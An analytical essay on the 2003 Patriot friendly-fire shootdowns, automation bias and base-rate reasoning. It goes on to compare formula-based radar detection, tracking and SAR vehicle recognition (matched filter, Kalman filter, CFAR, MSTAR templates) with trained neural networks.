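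The soldiers in the control station had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They were watching up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal (2004), and had engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The board says they had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the shootdowns, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The board's figure seems more reliable because the board had the witness statements. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

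### A missile track near Karbala

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017).

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to the official summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery. Each unit's report made the others more confident. The summary did not explain how an aircraft could be mistaken for a much faster missile.

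According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up one another's signals, and that the computers had then matched the resulting false targets with real aircraft. This hypothesis would explain why agreement between batteries was such weak evidence. As with DSMAC's frames, the same cause could produce the same error each time.

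The accounts also differ on the order to fire. The official summary says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives much the same account. Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before and during the invasion, relied partly on unnamed sources for these events. Hawley had studied the inquiry documents, so his version is probably closer to what happened. Once in the air, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

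Riggs adds that the operators could have called up the target's speed by pressing a tab, but the missiles had launched before anyone checked. At another battery about 100 miles further south, the symbol for the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown target to a missile. The officers there examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. If this account is right, the second aircraft survived because those officers had more time to check.

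The two shootdowns seem to have begun with different errors. Patriot was tracking a real aircraft when its criteria misclassified the Tornado. The F/A-18 shootdown began with a false track, which tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles could not have removed. Nobody can be certain of this sequence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Riggs reports that none of the data recorders were working in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18.

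### Four thousand sorties for every missile

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the computer mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, crews would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates.

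| Error rate per sortie | False missiles in 41,000 sorties | Share of all reported missiles that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

In a different war, with 200 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean that only about 1 in 2,000 reported missiles was actually a friendly aircraft. Operators would be right to trust the classifier's missile reports much more, even though the classifier would be no better.

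US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, when aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, a rate of about one per 20,000 sorties. But the batteries carried out only eleven engagements, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft.

These figures are rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot, while several of the roughly 60 batteries could detect the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The number of shootdowns also understates the computer's mistakes, since crews often held their fire; Riggs writes of hundreds of false missile tracks. Besides the missiles in the nine engagements, Iraq fired several that Patriot did not engage, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

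The same reasoning shows that the missing IFF reply proved little. Suppose that friendly aircraft fail to answer 5% of the time and missiles never answer. Silence then divides the odds in favour of a friendly aircraft by 20, from about 4,600 to 1 to about 230 to 1, which still strongly favours a friendly aircraft. The true failure rate is not public, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Almost all the evidence for a missile therefore had to come from the flight profile. Enemy aircraft were an unlikely explanation, because none flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

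A soldier who knew all this could still have reason to fire. At an error rate of one in 10,000, about 69% of the missile symbols would be real, and intelligence briefings had warned of chemical warheads. But the calculation is a strong reason to use any spare seconds to check the speed or ask another unit. It also helps explain why the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would leave fewer opportunities for a rare mistake.

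### What the crews had learned to trust

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats with little attention to false alarms. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study by the Washington research centre CSET, adds that official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default.

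Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on a machine's answer. Hawley argues in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it can make a partly automated weapon fully automated in practice, because the person who should check the computer merely confirms its answer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, but they relied on the computer's classification and a missing IFF reply.

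Operators had not been told of known reasons to doubt Patriot's classifications. Hawley found that a series of Army tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and operator training did not cover the test results. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan saw false missiles before the invasion, but nobody told the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines.

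Some crews did not trust Patriot blindly. In Kuwait before the war, Riggs watched soldiers follow what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The target was a Navy F/A-18. The unit that later shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 therefore knew that the system could show false missiles. Riggs's sources say the track that led to the shootdown looked unusually credible because several batteries were following it and the computer predicted that it would hit the battery that fired. The next day, the same battery saw fifteen missiles on its display at once and did not fire, because its officers no longer trusted the display.

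Giving people more authority doesn't always help either. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. CSET contrasts this with Patriot because the Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgement, and the crew reported a descending military aircraft when the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian one. To check a computer's first answer usefully, people need time, and information that doesn't depend on that answer, including when the answer comes from a trained model.

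### Criteria for another war

Because engineers had written the criteria for anti-radiation missiles explicitly, the Royal Air Force board could compare them with the missiles Iraq was known to have. The board needed only one accident to identify the fault and which way to correct it. Engineers could then narrow a limit and work out which missiles the new rule would miss. A neural network may have no such limit to read, so correcting a similar fault usually means collecting more examples and retraining.

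Narrower criteria set for Iraq's missiles might miss those of another country, so somebody would have to review the criteria before each deployment. The broad criteria spared the Army that work and protected against unexpected missiles, but they put at risk every friendly aircraft that resembled any missile in the world.

The criteria were just as readable before the war, but this did not prevent the accident. A systems engineer told Hawley that the engagement logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US missile-defence system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. For Safeguard, speed mattered more than avoiding a few mistakes. Patriot worked lower down, among far more ambiguous objects, and the Army's first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army came to rely on that mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which it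 believed Patriot had done well against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. It also wrote new software to correct many of the faults from 2003. When soldiers used the software in an operational test, Hawley's team found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". He attributed part of the problem to the crews' training, which still fell short of what the more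 complicated system required.

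## Radar detection by formula and by neural network

Patriot's designers had to judge which speeds and heights indicated a missile. In the earlier step of detection, a computer decides whether an echo contains any target. If engineers know exactly how the signal and the noise behave, they can derive the best possible rule for this decision instead of relying on judgment, and training cannot improve on that rule. A neural network can detect more targets only where real echoes differ from what the engineers assumed.

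### The best rule when signal and noise are known

Suppose that a simple radar gives one of four readings, and that engineers know how often each occurs with and without a target:

| Reading | Probability without a target | Probability with a target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 0.2 |
| Weak | 8% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Medium | 1.5% | 25% | 17 |
| Strong | 0.5% | 25% | 50 |

If the user accepts a false alarm rate of up to 2%, the best choice is to report a target at medium and strong readings. This gives a false alarm rate of 2% and detects half of all targets. Reporting a quarter of the weak readings instead would give the same false alarm rate but detect only 7.5% of targets. The best rule includes readings in order of their ratio, highest first, until the false alarm rate reaches the limit.

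The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which RAND also applied to map matching. A likelihood-ratio test reports a target when this ratio exceeds a threshold, which the user sets to give an acceptable false alarm rate. *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) restates the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that no rule with the same false alarm rate has a higher detection probability than this test. The lemma also covers trained models, because any detector, including a neural network, is a rule for choosing which readings to report.

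A real echo consists of hundreds of numbers, but for a pulse of known shape in independent, bell-shaped noise the ratio is still simple. Let s₁ to sₙ be the shape of the pulse, x₁ to xₙ the received samples and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Then

likelihood ratio = exp[ (s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ)/σ² − (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/(2σ²) ].

Only the first sum depends on the measurement. The detector can therefore multiply each received sample by the corresponding value of the pulse, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. Engineers call this the matched filter.

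Adding up the products can reveal an echo that is invisible in any single sample. Suppose the pulse lasts 200 samples and the echo is only 0.3 times as strong as the noise in each. Over the whole pulse, the echo adds up to 60, while the noise, which partly cancels out, grows only to √200, or about 14. The echo is then 4.2 standard deviations above zero. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the matched filter detects it 88% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a detector that looks at one sample.

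Clutter complicates this because its samples vary together. The matched filter for that case, in the form that Meena, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching*, use as their reference, is

|pᴴ Σ⁻¹ y|² / (pᴴ Σ⁻¹ p) > threshold.

Here y is the list of received samples, p is the pattern that a target would produce, and H marks the conjugate transpose of p. Σ is the noise covariance matrix, which records how strong the noise is in each sample and how it is correlated between samples. Its inverse gives less weight to combinations of samples in which the noise is strong. The squaring removes the echo's phase, which the radar cannot predict.

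Meena and colleagues tested how close a trained detector comes to this limit. They simulated measurements of 16 pulses in normally distributed clutter and receiver noise, and trained a small network on 10,000 measurements without a target. The network converts each measurement into numbers that should look like standard noise if there is no target, and the program reports a target if the numbers are too large. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector found about as many weak and strong echoes as the matched filter, and slightly fewer of medium strength.

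The network clearly beat several adaptive formulas, which have to estimate Σ from a few target-free measurements. But the researchers gave those formulas only 32 such measurements, while the network had 10,000. From 10,000 measurements an engineer could estimate a 16-by-16 matrix almost exactly, and the adaptive formula would then practically equal the matched filter. So the network's advantage in this test probably came from the extra data. (The small number is realistic for a radar that must estimate the clutter on the spot, because only nearby cells are likely to have similar clutter.)

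### The same limit in tracking

The Kalman filter has a similar guarantee. It describes the target and the measurement with two equations:

next state = F × current state + random disturbance

measurement = H × current state + measurement noise

The state usually contains the target's position and speed. F describes how the target moves, for instance in a straight line at constant speed, and H describes what the radar measures. In the earlier example, the prediction has an error of 10 metres and the radar has an error of 20, so the weight on the measurement, called the Kalman gain, is 10²/(10² + 20²) = 0.2. The combined estimate has an error of √(0.8 × 10²), or about 8.9 metres, which is smaller than the error of either source.

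No method has a smaller average squared error than the Kalman filter if F and H are correct, the noise follows a bell curve and is independent from one moment to the next, and the engineers know the size of the noise and the initial uncertainty about the target. Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) add in *Recursive KalmanNet* that if the noise does not follow a bell curve, the filter is still the best linear method, meaning the best of those that only multiply measurements by weights and add the results. In that case, a nonlinear method such as a neural network may do better.

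*Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) shows this limit in a simulation of an object moving in a circle, where all the assumptions hold. The best trained filter, with nearly 400,000 parameters, had exactly the same error as the Kalman filter. It had to learn the motion from 100 example paths, while the Kalman filter was given the formula for it, so a tie is a respectable result. An ordinary recurrent network with no built-in filter equations had about 67 times the mean squared error.

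The same researchers also tested filters on recordings of a small drone that located itself by radio while flying indoors. A hand-tuned Kalman-type filter had an average error of 15.5 centimetres, and the best trained filter had 11.1. The hand-tuned filter assumed constant velocity, but the researchers kept only one measurement per second, and a drone can turn a lot in that time. The trained filter kept the Kalman equations and used neural networks for the motion and the gain. A general-purpose network without those equations did slightly worse than the hand-tuned filter, at 16.2 centimetres. These figures come from only three test flights.

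Comparisons like this can mislead if the researchers optimise only one side. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023), in *Optimization or Architecture*, built a neural-network tracker for a Doppler radar, which measures a target's position and its speed towards or away from the radar. On simulated targets that turned and accelerated, the network was more accurate than a Kalman filter whose noise settings came from the usual estimates. When the researchers optimised those settings on the same training paths, the Kalman filter was more accurate than the network, even though its equations had not changed.

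Correct noise estimates aren't necessarily the best settings for a Kalman filter once another of its assumptions fails. If an aircraft turns while the filter assumes straight flight, overestimating the random disturbance in the aircraft's motion can help, because the filter then relies more on new measurements. Greenberg and colleagues found ten earlier studies that had compared an optimised network with a Kalman filter not optimised in the same way, so none of them could show whether the network itself had improved the results.

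Results on road traffic are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation on automotive radar data in which KalmanNet, a Kalman filter with a trained gain, was less accurate and less stable than a rule-based filter. The paper's improved version of KalmanNet had an average forward position error of 0.27 metres on recordings from Delft, against 0.74 metres for the better of two classical filters, although that filter estimated sideways speed more accurately. But the basic KalmanNet also beat both classical filters on position this time, with an error of 0.29 metres. The researchers say they did not tune the classical filters intensively, which could explain much of the difference.

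### A threshold that follows the noise

The matched filter scores each cell of the radar's grid, and the radar still needs a threshold for those scores. A fixed threshold is unreliable because noise and clutter change in strength. If the noise power doubles, a threshold set for one false alarm in a million cells will produce one in a thousand.

Constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detectors set the detection threshold for each cell by estimating the noise around it. The simplest version, cell averaging, multiplies the average power of nearby cells by a constant chosen to give the desired false alarm rate. It skips the cells immediately next to the one under test because a target's echo may spill into them.

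Most such detectors work with the squared amplitude of the echo, or its power, according to *Super-Resolution of Range-Doppler Maps* (2026). For bell-shaped noise with average power μ, the chance that the power in a cell exceeds a threshold T is

P = e^(−T/μ).

If engineers knew the mean noise power μ, they would set the detection threshold at T = μ × ln(1/P), where P is the allowed probability of a false alarm. For P of one in a million, T is 13.8 times the mean noise power.

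In practice they have only the average m of the N neighbours, which varies by chance, so they set T = αm and look for the right multiplier α. For a given m the false alarm probability is e^(−αm/μ). Averaging this over all the values that m can take multiplies together one factor of 1/(1 + α/N) for each neighbour. The overall false alarm probability is therefore

P = (1 + α/N)^(−N),

and solving for the multiplier gives

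α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1).

For 16 neighbours and P of one in a million, the multiplier α is about 21.9. This is higher than the 13.8 that applies when the average is known, because it allows for times when the neighbours happen to be quiet. Using 13.8 with the estimated average would give about 47 false alarms per million cells. With 64 neighbours, α drops to 15.4.

The noise power μ no longer appears in the result, so the false alarm rate is the same in light and heavy interference. But the higher threshold makes the radar miss more targets. If a target's echo fluctuates as randomly as noise but is 100 times as strong on average, the detection probability is 87% when the noise level is known and 81% when it is estimated from 16 neighbours.

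### Clutter edges and neighbouring targets

The derivation assumes that the neighbouring cells contain the same noise as the cell under test. At a coastline or the edge of a rain shower, half of them may not. If clutter is ten times as strong on one side of the edge and the cell under test is just inside the stronger clutter, the average is too low and false alarms become much more frequent. If the cell is just outside the stronger clutter, the average is too high and the detector misses targets. A second target among the neighbouring cells also raises the average.

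The same mathematics gives the size of these errors for N = 16 and a planned rate of one in a million. The target is again 100 times as strong as the noise or clutter in its own cell:

| Situation | False alarms per million cells | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same noise everywhere | 1 | 81% |
| Just inside strong clutter | about 360 | 89% |
| Just outside strong clutter | practically none | 32% |
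| One equally strong target among the neighbours | practically none | 34% |
| Two such targets | practically none | 15% |

Two aircraft in formation can thus hide each other, even though each would be easy to detect alone.

Engineers have written many variants to reduce these errors, and *Unfolding Target Detection with State Space Model* (Yu and Wu, 2024) describes several. The "greatest of" version averages the two sides separately and uses the higher average, which limits false alarms at clutter edges but makes neighbouring targets more of a problem. The "smallest of" version uses the lower average and has the opposite effects. Ordered-statistic CFAR sorts the neighbours by power and uses the one at a chosen rank, so a few very strong cells have little influence. An engineer has to choose a variant based on which problem is most likely, and the best one over open sea may work poorly near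 a coast.

*CFARNet* (Liang, Cai and colleagues, 2025; not the network of the same name by Diskin and colleagues) illustrates the problem with three simulated targets at angles of 5, 6 and 7 degrees. Cell-averaging CFAR accurately located only the target at 7 degrees, while a convolutional network located all three. Over many simulations, with targets sometimes as little as one degree apart, 90% of the angle estimates had errors below 0.28 degrees with CFAR and below 0.06 degrees with the network.

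When the targets were at least five degrees apart, the network still measured angles better, but the CFAR version was slightly more accurate in range and speed. The network also had the advantage of being given the number of targets, K, which a radar in use would not have. Its program selects the K highest scores, so it cannot report too many targets.

### Recent comparisons

*Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (Bauw, 2026) describes a more demanding test. Bauw, who works at the French aerospace research agency ONERA, simulated radar signals with up to 119 targets spread over 1,000 distance cells. One program applied a matched filter and then cell-averaging CFAR with 20 neighbours and a planned false alarm rate of one in a thousand. A small neural network instead took in the whole raw signal and scored every cell.

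Bauw trained the network separately on two sets of signals. The basic set had about 206,000 signals, all containing targets with undistorted echoes. The enriched set had about 919,000, including many without targets, some with echoes of a different kind of pulse, and some with echoes of slightly reduced bandwidth (a narrower range of frequencies). The test signals had more noise than either set, irregular spacing between targets, and some echoes much weaker than any in training.

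| Test signals | Network, basic training | Network, enriched training | Matched filter and CFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: detection probability | 12.6% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| Strong echoes | 22.4% | 27.8% | 17.1% |
| Weak echoes | 2.8% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Normal bandwidth | 23.8% | 28.5% | 25.7% |
| Reduced bandwidth | 1.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| All: false alarm rate | 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.11% |

The network performed worse than the formula after basic training but better after enriched training. Every detection probability is low because Bauw deliberately chose a very hard problem. Even on this problem, the CFAR detector's false alarm rate was close to the planned 0.1%.

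The detection probabilities are not directly comparable, though, because the network with enriched training produced about a hundredth as many false alarms as the formula. A lower threshold would have let it detect more targets, so the table probably understates its advantage and does not establish which method is better for weak echoes. The table does show that the network performed unevenly. From strong to weak echoes, its detection probability fell by almost three quarters, while the formula's fell by less than a third. The reduced bandwidth in the test lay between two values from the enriched training set, yet the network still missed more than 93% of the targets at that bandwidth. Bauw suggests that even more varied training data could help.

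In *Machine Learning Models for Improved Tracking from Range-Doppler Map Images*, Hou, Greenwood and Kumar (2024) studied an airborne radar used to find moving vehicles. The radar produces an image with distance along one axis and speed towards or away from the radar along the other, and a vehicle covers about one pixel. The standard method suppresses ground clutter with a formula called space-time adaptive processing (STAP), then applies constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. They compared this method with a U-Net, a convolutional network that condenses an image and then restores it to full size so that it can give each pixel a score.

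At one false alarm per million pixels, or about two per image, the U-Net detected 86% of targets and the standard method 76%. The U-Net's detections also produced better tracks when combined with a second network that estimated their uncertainty. In a scenario with vehicles that stopped and turned, the average position error dropped from about 140 metres to 10, although the tracker followed the vehicles for slightly less of the time.

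These results come from simulated images. The researchers made 8,000 training images from the noise and clutter in only eight real images, and 400 test images from four others. They drew the clutter from bell-shaped distributions, so the U-Net's advantage cannot come from unusually shaped noise. More likely, it used differences in clutter strength across an image and the spill of a target's echo into the next pixel. CFAR treats pixels as independent and equally noisy, which is why Hou and colleagues call it optimal in theory but not in practice.

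Yu and Wu report a much larger gain with real measurements. They collected 2,222 samples from people in an office, a corridor and an activity room, at distances of up to six metres. Their trained model follows the steps of CFAR, but an optimiser sets the numbers used in those steps. At a false alarm rate of 0.06%, its detection rate was 92.6%, compared with 7.8% for cell-averaging CFAR and 12.6% for the best CFAR variant.

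Expecting such a gain from an air-defence radar would be a mistake. Yu and Wu labelled the radar data automatically, using image-recognition programs that outlined the people in pictures from a depth camera beside the radar. The detection rate is the share of radar cells inside these outlines that the detector reports, not the share of people it finds. CFAR looks for a cell that stands out from its neighbours, but a nearby person covers many cells, and neighbouring cells that belong to the same person raise the threshold. CFAR may therefore have found many of the people while missing most of their cells. The trained model had examples of exactly the kind of outline that the researchers used for scoring.

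Sea clutter is closer to military use, and its strength varies too much for simple noise models. In *Radar Intelligent Detection with Coarse-Grained Labels* (2026), a detector trained on coarse labels found more targets than each of four CFAR variants at every target echo strength tested, from equal to the clutter to about 12 times as strong. It did almost as well as a network trained on labels that marked each target's exact distance cell, which are expensive to produce.

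In these comparisons, trained detectors generally do better than the formula when the data have structure that it leaves out, such as overlapping echoes, uneven clutter or noise that does not follow a bell curve. In *Learning to Detect with Constant False Alarm Rate* (2022), the classical test performed well when the noise followed a bell curve, but two networks clearly beat it when the researchers changed the noise distribution.

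An engineer can sometimes put the missing structure into a better formula instead. Diskin and colleagues did this for noise of a known but irregular shape, and the exact formula was the best of their four detectors. But it took 25 milliseconds to process 10,000 measurements, while their networks took 0.8 milliseconds.

### Computing cost

A trained detector can replace a complicated formula and need less computation, but it rarely needs less than a simple one. Cell averaging takes only a few operations per cell, because the program can update a running sum as it moves from cell to cell. Hou and colleagues' U-Net needs 761 billion operations for an image of about two million pixels, or roughly 360,000 per pixel. It took half a second on a powerful desktop processor. The standard method also includes STAP, which needed little computation in their simulation with two antenna channels but needs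 much more with the twenty or so that some real radars have.

Computers on aircraft are often very limited. Lallouet, Enderli and colleagues, most of whom work at the French defence company Thales, note in *Searching Efficient Deep Architectures for Radar Target Detection using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) that a radar may have only an ordinary processor and must keep up with incoming data. They used a search program to test many network designs for detecting aircraft against simulated ground clutter. The best design had 48,209 parameters, compared with 120,441 in the original network, with a slightly higher detection probability and practically the same false alarm rate.

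Computing time matters less for tracking. The trained filter in *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* took 0.18 seconds to process a 100-second drone flight, compared with 0.07 seconds for the hand-tuned filter.

### A false alarm rate without a formula

With CFAR, engineers can derive the false alarm rate from assumptions they have written down, which they can't do with an ordinary trained detector. Diskin and colleagues trained networks on simulated signals with many noise levels. The networks were accurate overall, but at the same threshold their false alarm rate changed with the noise. To keep the rate below 1% at every noise level, a user had to set the threshold for the worst one, and then missed more targets at all the others.

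To keep the false alarm rate constant as noise changes, Diskin and colleagues added a penalty during training. For each noise level, the program collects the network's scores on signals without a target, and the penalty grows with the differences between these sets of scores. The resulting networks had a nearly constant false alarm rate and were only slightly less accurate. However, the method requires a simulator in which researchers can vary the noise freely. Diskin and colleagues also say that very low false alarm rates are still difficult to achieve because each training step then needs many examples.

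A trained tracking filter can also report its uncertainty inaccurately. A French follow-up study of *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) found that the filter stayed close to the best possible accuracy when the measurement noise differed from that in training, but its reported uncertainty did not always match its actual errors. This matters when another program uses the uncertainty to decide, for example, whether two detections belong to the same aircraft.

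CFAR's calculated false alarm rate can also be wrong, for example at a clutter edge. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025), which presents another hand-written variant, therefore distinguishes the false alarm rate a user sets from the rate measured in a test. If the two differ, an engineer can check whether the neighbouring cells had the same noise level, whether they contained another target, and whether the noise had the expected distribution.

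Engineers have to measure a trained detector's false-alarm rate from the start. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, they need about three million independent target-free cells with no false alarms. Two of Hou and colleagues' images contain more cells than that, but cells in the same image share the same stretch of ground and weather, so they are far from independent. If the radar moves from desert to coast, the engineers have to collect target-free data there and measure the rate again.

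## Vehicle recognition in radar images by template and by network

After a radar detects an object, a recogniser identifies it. No short formula describes how a tank appears in a radar image, so engineers long relied on stored images of each vehicle. If training helps most where formulas are lacking, it should help here. Researchers can check this because they have tested both stored images and trained models on the same set of military vehicles since the 1990s.

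### A different image from every side

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft gathers along its flight path into a detailed image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. The image looks like a grainy aerial photograph. But most surfaces in a photograph scatter light in all directions, whereas the metal sides of a vehicle reflect radar waves more like mirrors. Kreucher explains in *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks* that the echo therefore depends strongly on the direction from which the radar views the vehicle.

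Suppose a truck has a flat side two metres long and the radar has a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, about the same as in the tests below. Seen square-on, the side appears as a bright line. If the truck turns by just under half a degree, the round trip to the far end of the side becomes one wavelength longer than the round trip to the near end, and the echoes from different parts of the side cancel out. In practice the line fades over a few degrees, because a detailed image combines echoes from about three degrees of viewing angle. Inside corners stay bright from many more directions because they reflect the pulse back to the radar. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) points out such a bright spot on an army truck, where two walls of the truck bed meet the floor.

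The vehicle also casts a radar shadow, whose length depends on the depression angle, the radar beam's angle below the horizontal. A vehicle 2.3 metres tall casts a shadow of 8.6 metres at 15 degrees but only 2.3 metres at 45. An engineer could write a good rule for a tank seen from one direction, but the rule would fail once the tank turned a few degrees.

### The MSTAR images

Most published tests use images from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory collected the images in the 1990s and released some to the public. The usual set covers ten types of military vehicle: two tanks, an infantry fighting vehicle, three wheeled armoured vehicles, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle in the centre at a resolution of about 0.3 metres, and the set includes views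 of each vehicle from all sides.

In the standard tests, researchers train on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list the images available for each vehicle, which add up as follows:

| Test | Vehicle types | Training images (17°) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
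| Standard, with three different T-72 tanks and three BMP-2 fighting vehicles | 10 | 3,671 | 3,203 (15°) |
| Standard, with one of each | 10 | 2,747 | 2,425 (15°) |
| Steeper angles | 3 | 896 | 863 (30°) and 878 (45°) |

Researchers have also made the tests harder by adding noise, blanking out part of the vehicle, or testing on a variant that was missing from the training images. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 harder versions, so the scores two papers report "on MSTAR" may come from different tests.

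### Lincoln Laboratory's template classifier

Novak and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, worked on a system meant to reduce the workload of image analysts. At the time, seven analysts and a supervisor typically needed about thirty minutes to report on the vehicles in an area. With the new system, two analysts and a supervisor could do it in five minutes.

A CFAR detector first picks out bright objects. The next step, discrimination, measures features such as an object's diameter and discards objects that do not resemble vehicles. The template classifier then identifies the remaining objects. The table shows how the false alarms decreased, and what each rate would mean for the 140,000 square kilometres that the Global Hawk drone was expected to cover in a day:

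| After this step | Detection probability | False alarms per km² | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 30 | 4.2 million |
| Discrimination | 90% | 1 | 140,000 |
| Template classification | 80% | 0.1 | 14,000 |

The last rate comes from three false alarms in 30 square kilometres, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. Either way, the analysts still had a lot to check.

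To build a template, the engineers averaged images of one vehicle taken from nearly the same direction. Each template covers 5 degrees, so a full circle takes 72 templates per vehicle, or 720 for ten vehicles. The classifier compares a new image x with a template t by the mean squared error over all P pixels:

error = (1/P) × [ (x₁ − t₁)² + (x₂ − t₂)² + … + (x_P − t_P)² ].

The vehicle with the smallest error wins, and if no template fits well, the program answers "unknown".

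The new image may not line up exactly with the template, so the program also tries shifting it by up to 12 pixels in each direction, which gives 25 × 25 = 625 positions. A full search therefore takes 10 × 72 × 625 = 450,000 comparisons. The images are also large, because the program first sharpens the radar's 1-metre data mathematically to about 0.5 metres, which gives them nine times as many pixels.

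Novak and colleagues saved most of this work by searching in two stages:

1. A coarse stage compares the unsharpened image with a set of small templates, which takes about 1/81 of the work of the full search. It ranked the right vehicle first only 47.8% of the time, but the right vehicle was among its best five 95.4% of the time. Its estimate of the vehicle's direction was within 20 degrees about 95% of the time, apart from confusing front and back.
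2. A fine stage compares the sharpened image only with the best five vehicles. For each vehicle it uses nine templates around the estimated direction and nine around the opposite direction, and it tries only 81 shifts. That makes 5 × 18 × 81 = 7,290 comparisons.

The two stages together ran about thirty times faster than the full search and needed 11% more memory for templates, but accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.0%.

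Sharper images made a much bigger difference to accuracy:

| Radar resolution | Correct without sharpening | Correct with sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 m | 84.1% | not tested |
| 1.0 m | 45.4% | 73.4% |

A tank 7 metres long spans about 23 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 metres but only 7 at 1 metre, which leaves little detail to compare.

This test was in some ways harder than the standard ones on the public MSTAR images, because the researchers used different individual vehicles from those in the templates and included two types, a Humvee and a truck, that had no templates. At 0.3 metres without sharpening, the program misidentified only four of about 1,500 images of known types and labelled another 55 "unknown". Of those 55 images, 39 showed a T-72 with fuel drums on the back, which the T-72 in the templates lacked. Removing the armoured skirts from another T-72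 made almost no difference. The program did worse on the Humvee, mistaking it for another vehicle in 57 of 244 images, most often an armoured personnel carrier.

"Unknown" is a useful answer for an analyst, who can then look more closely. The standard MSTAR tests do not measure how well a system identifies vehicles as unknown, because every vehicle in them belongs to one of the ten known types.

The method's main drawback is the size of its library. Every new vehicle needs 72 more templates, and so does every configuration or depression angle whose images differ too much from the existing templates. Ten vehicles in three configurations, seen at four depression angles, would need 8,640 templates, each made from a measured or simulated radar image.

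### What convolutional networks replaced

Radar recognition already used training before convolutional networks arrived around 2015. *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (2016) describes the usual recogniser of the time as a set of hand-designed features followed by a trainable classifier. Even the discrimination step at Lincoln Laboratory used some weights calculated from example images. The new networks replaced the hand-designed features with filters set by training.

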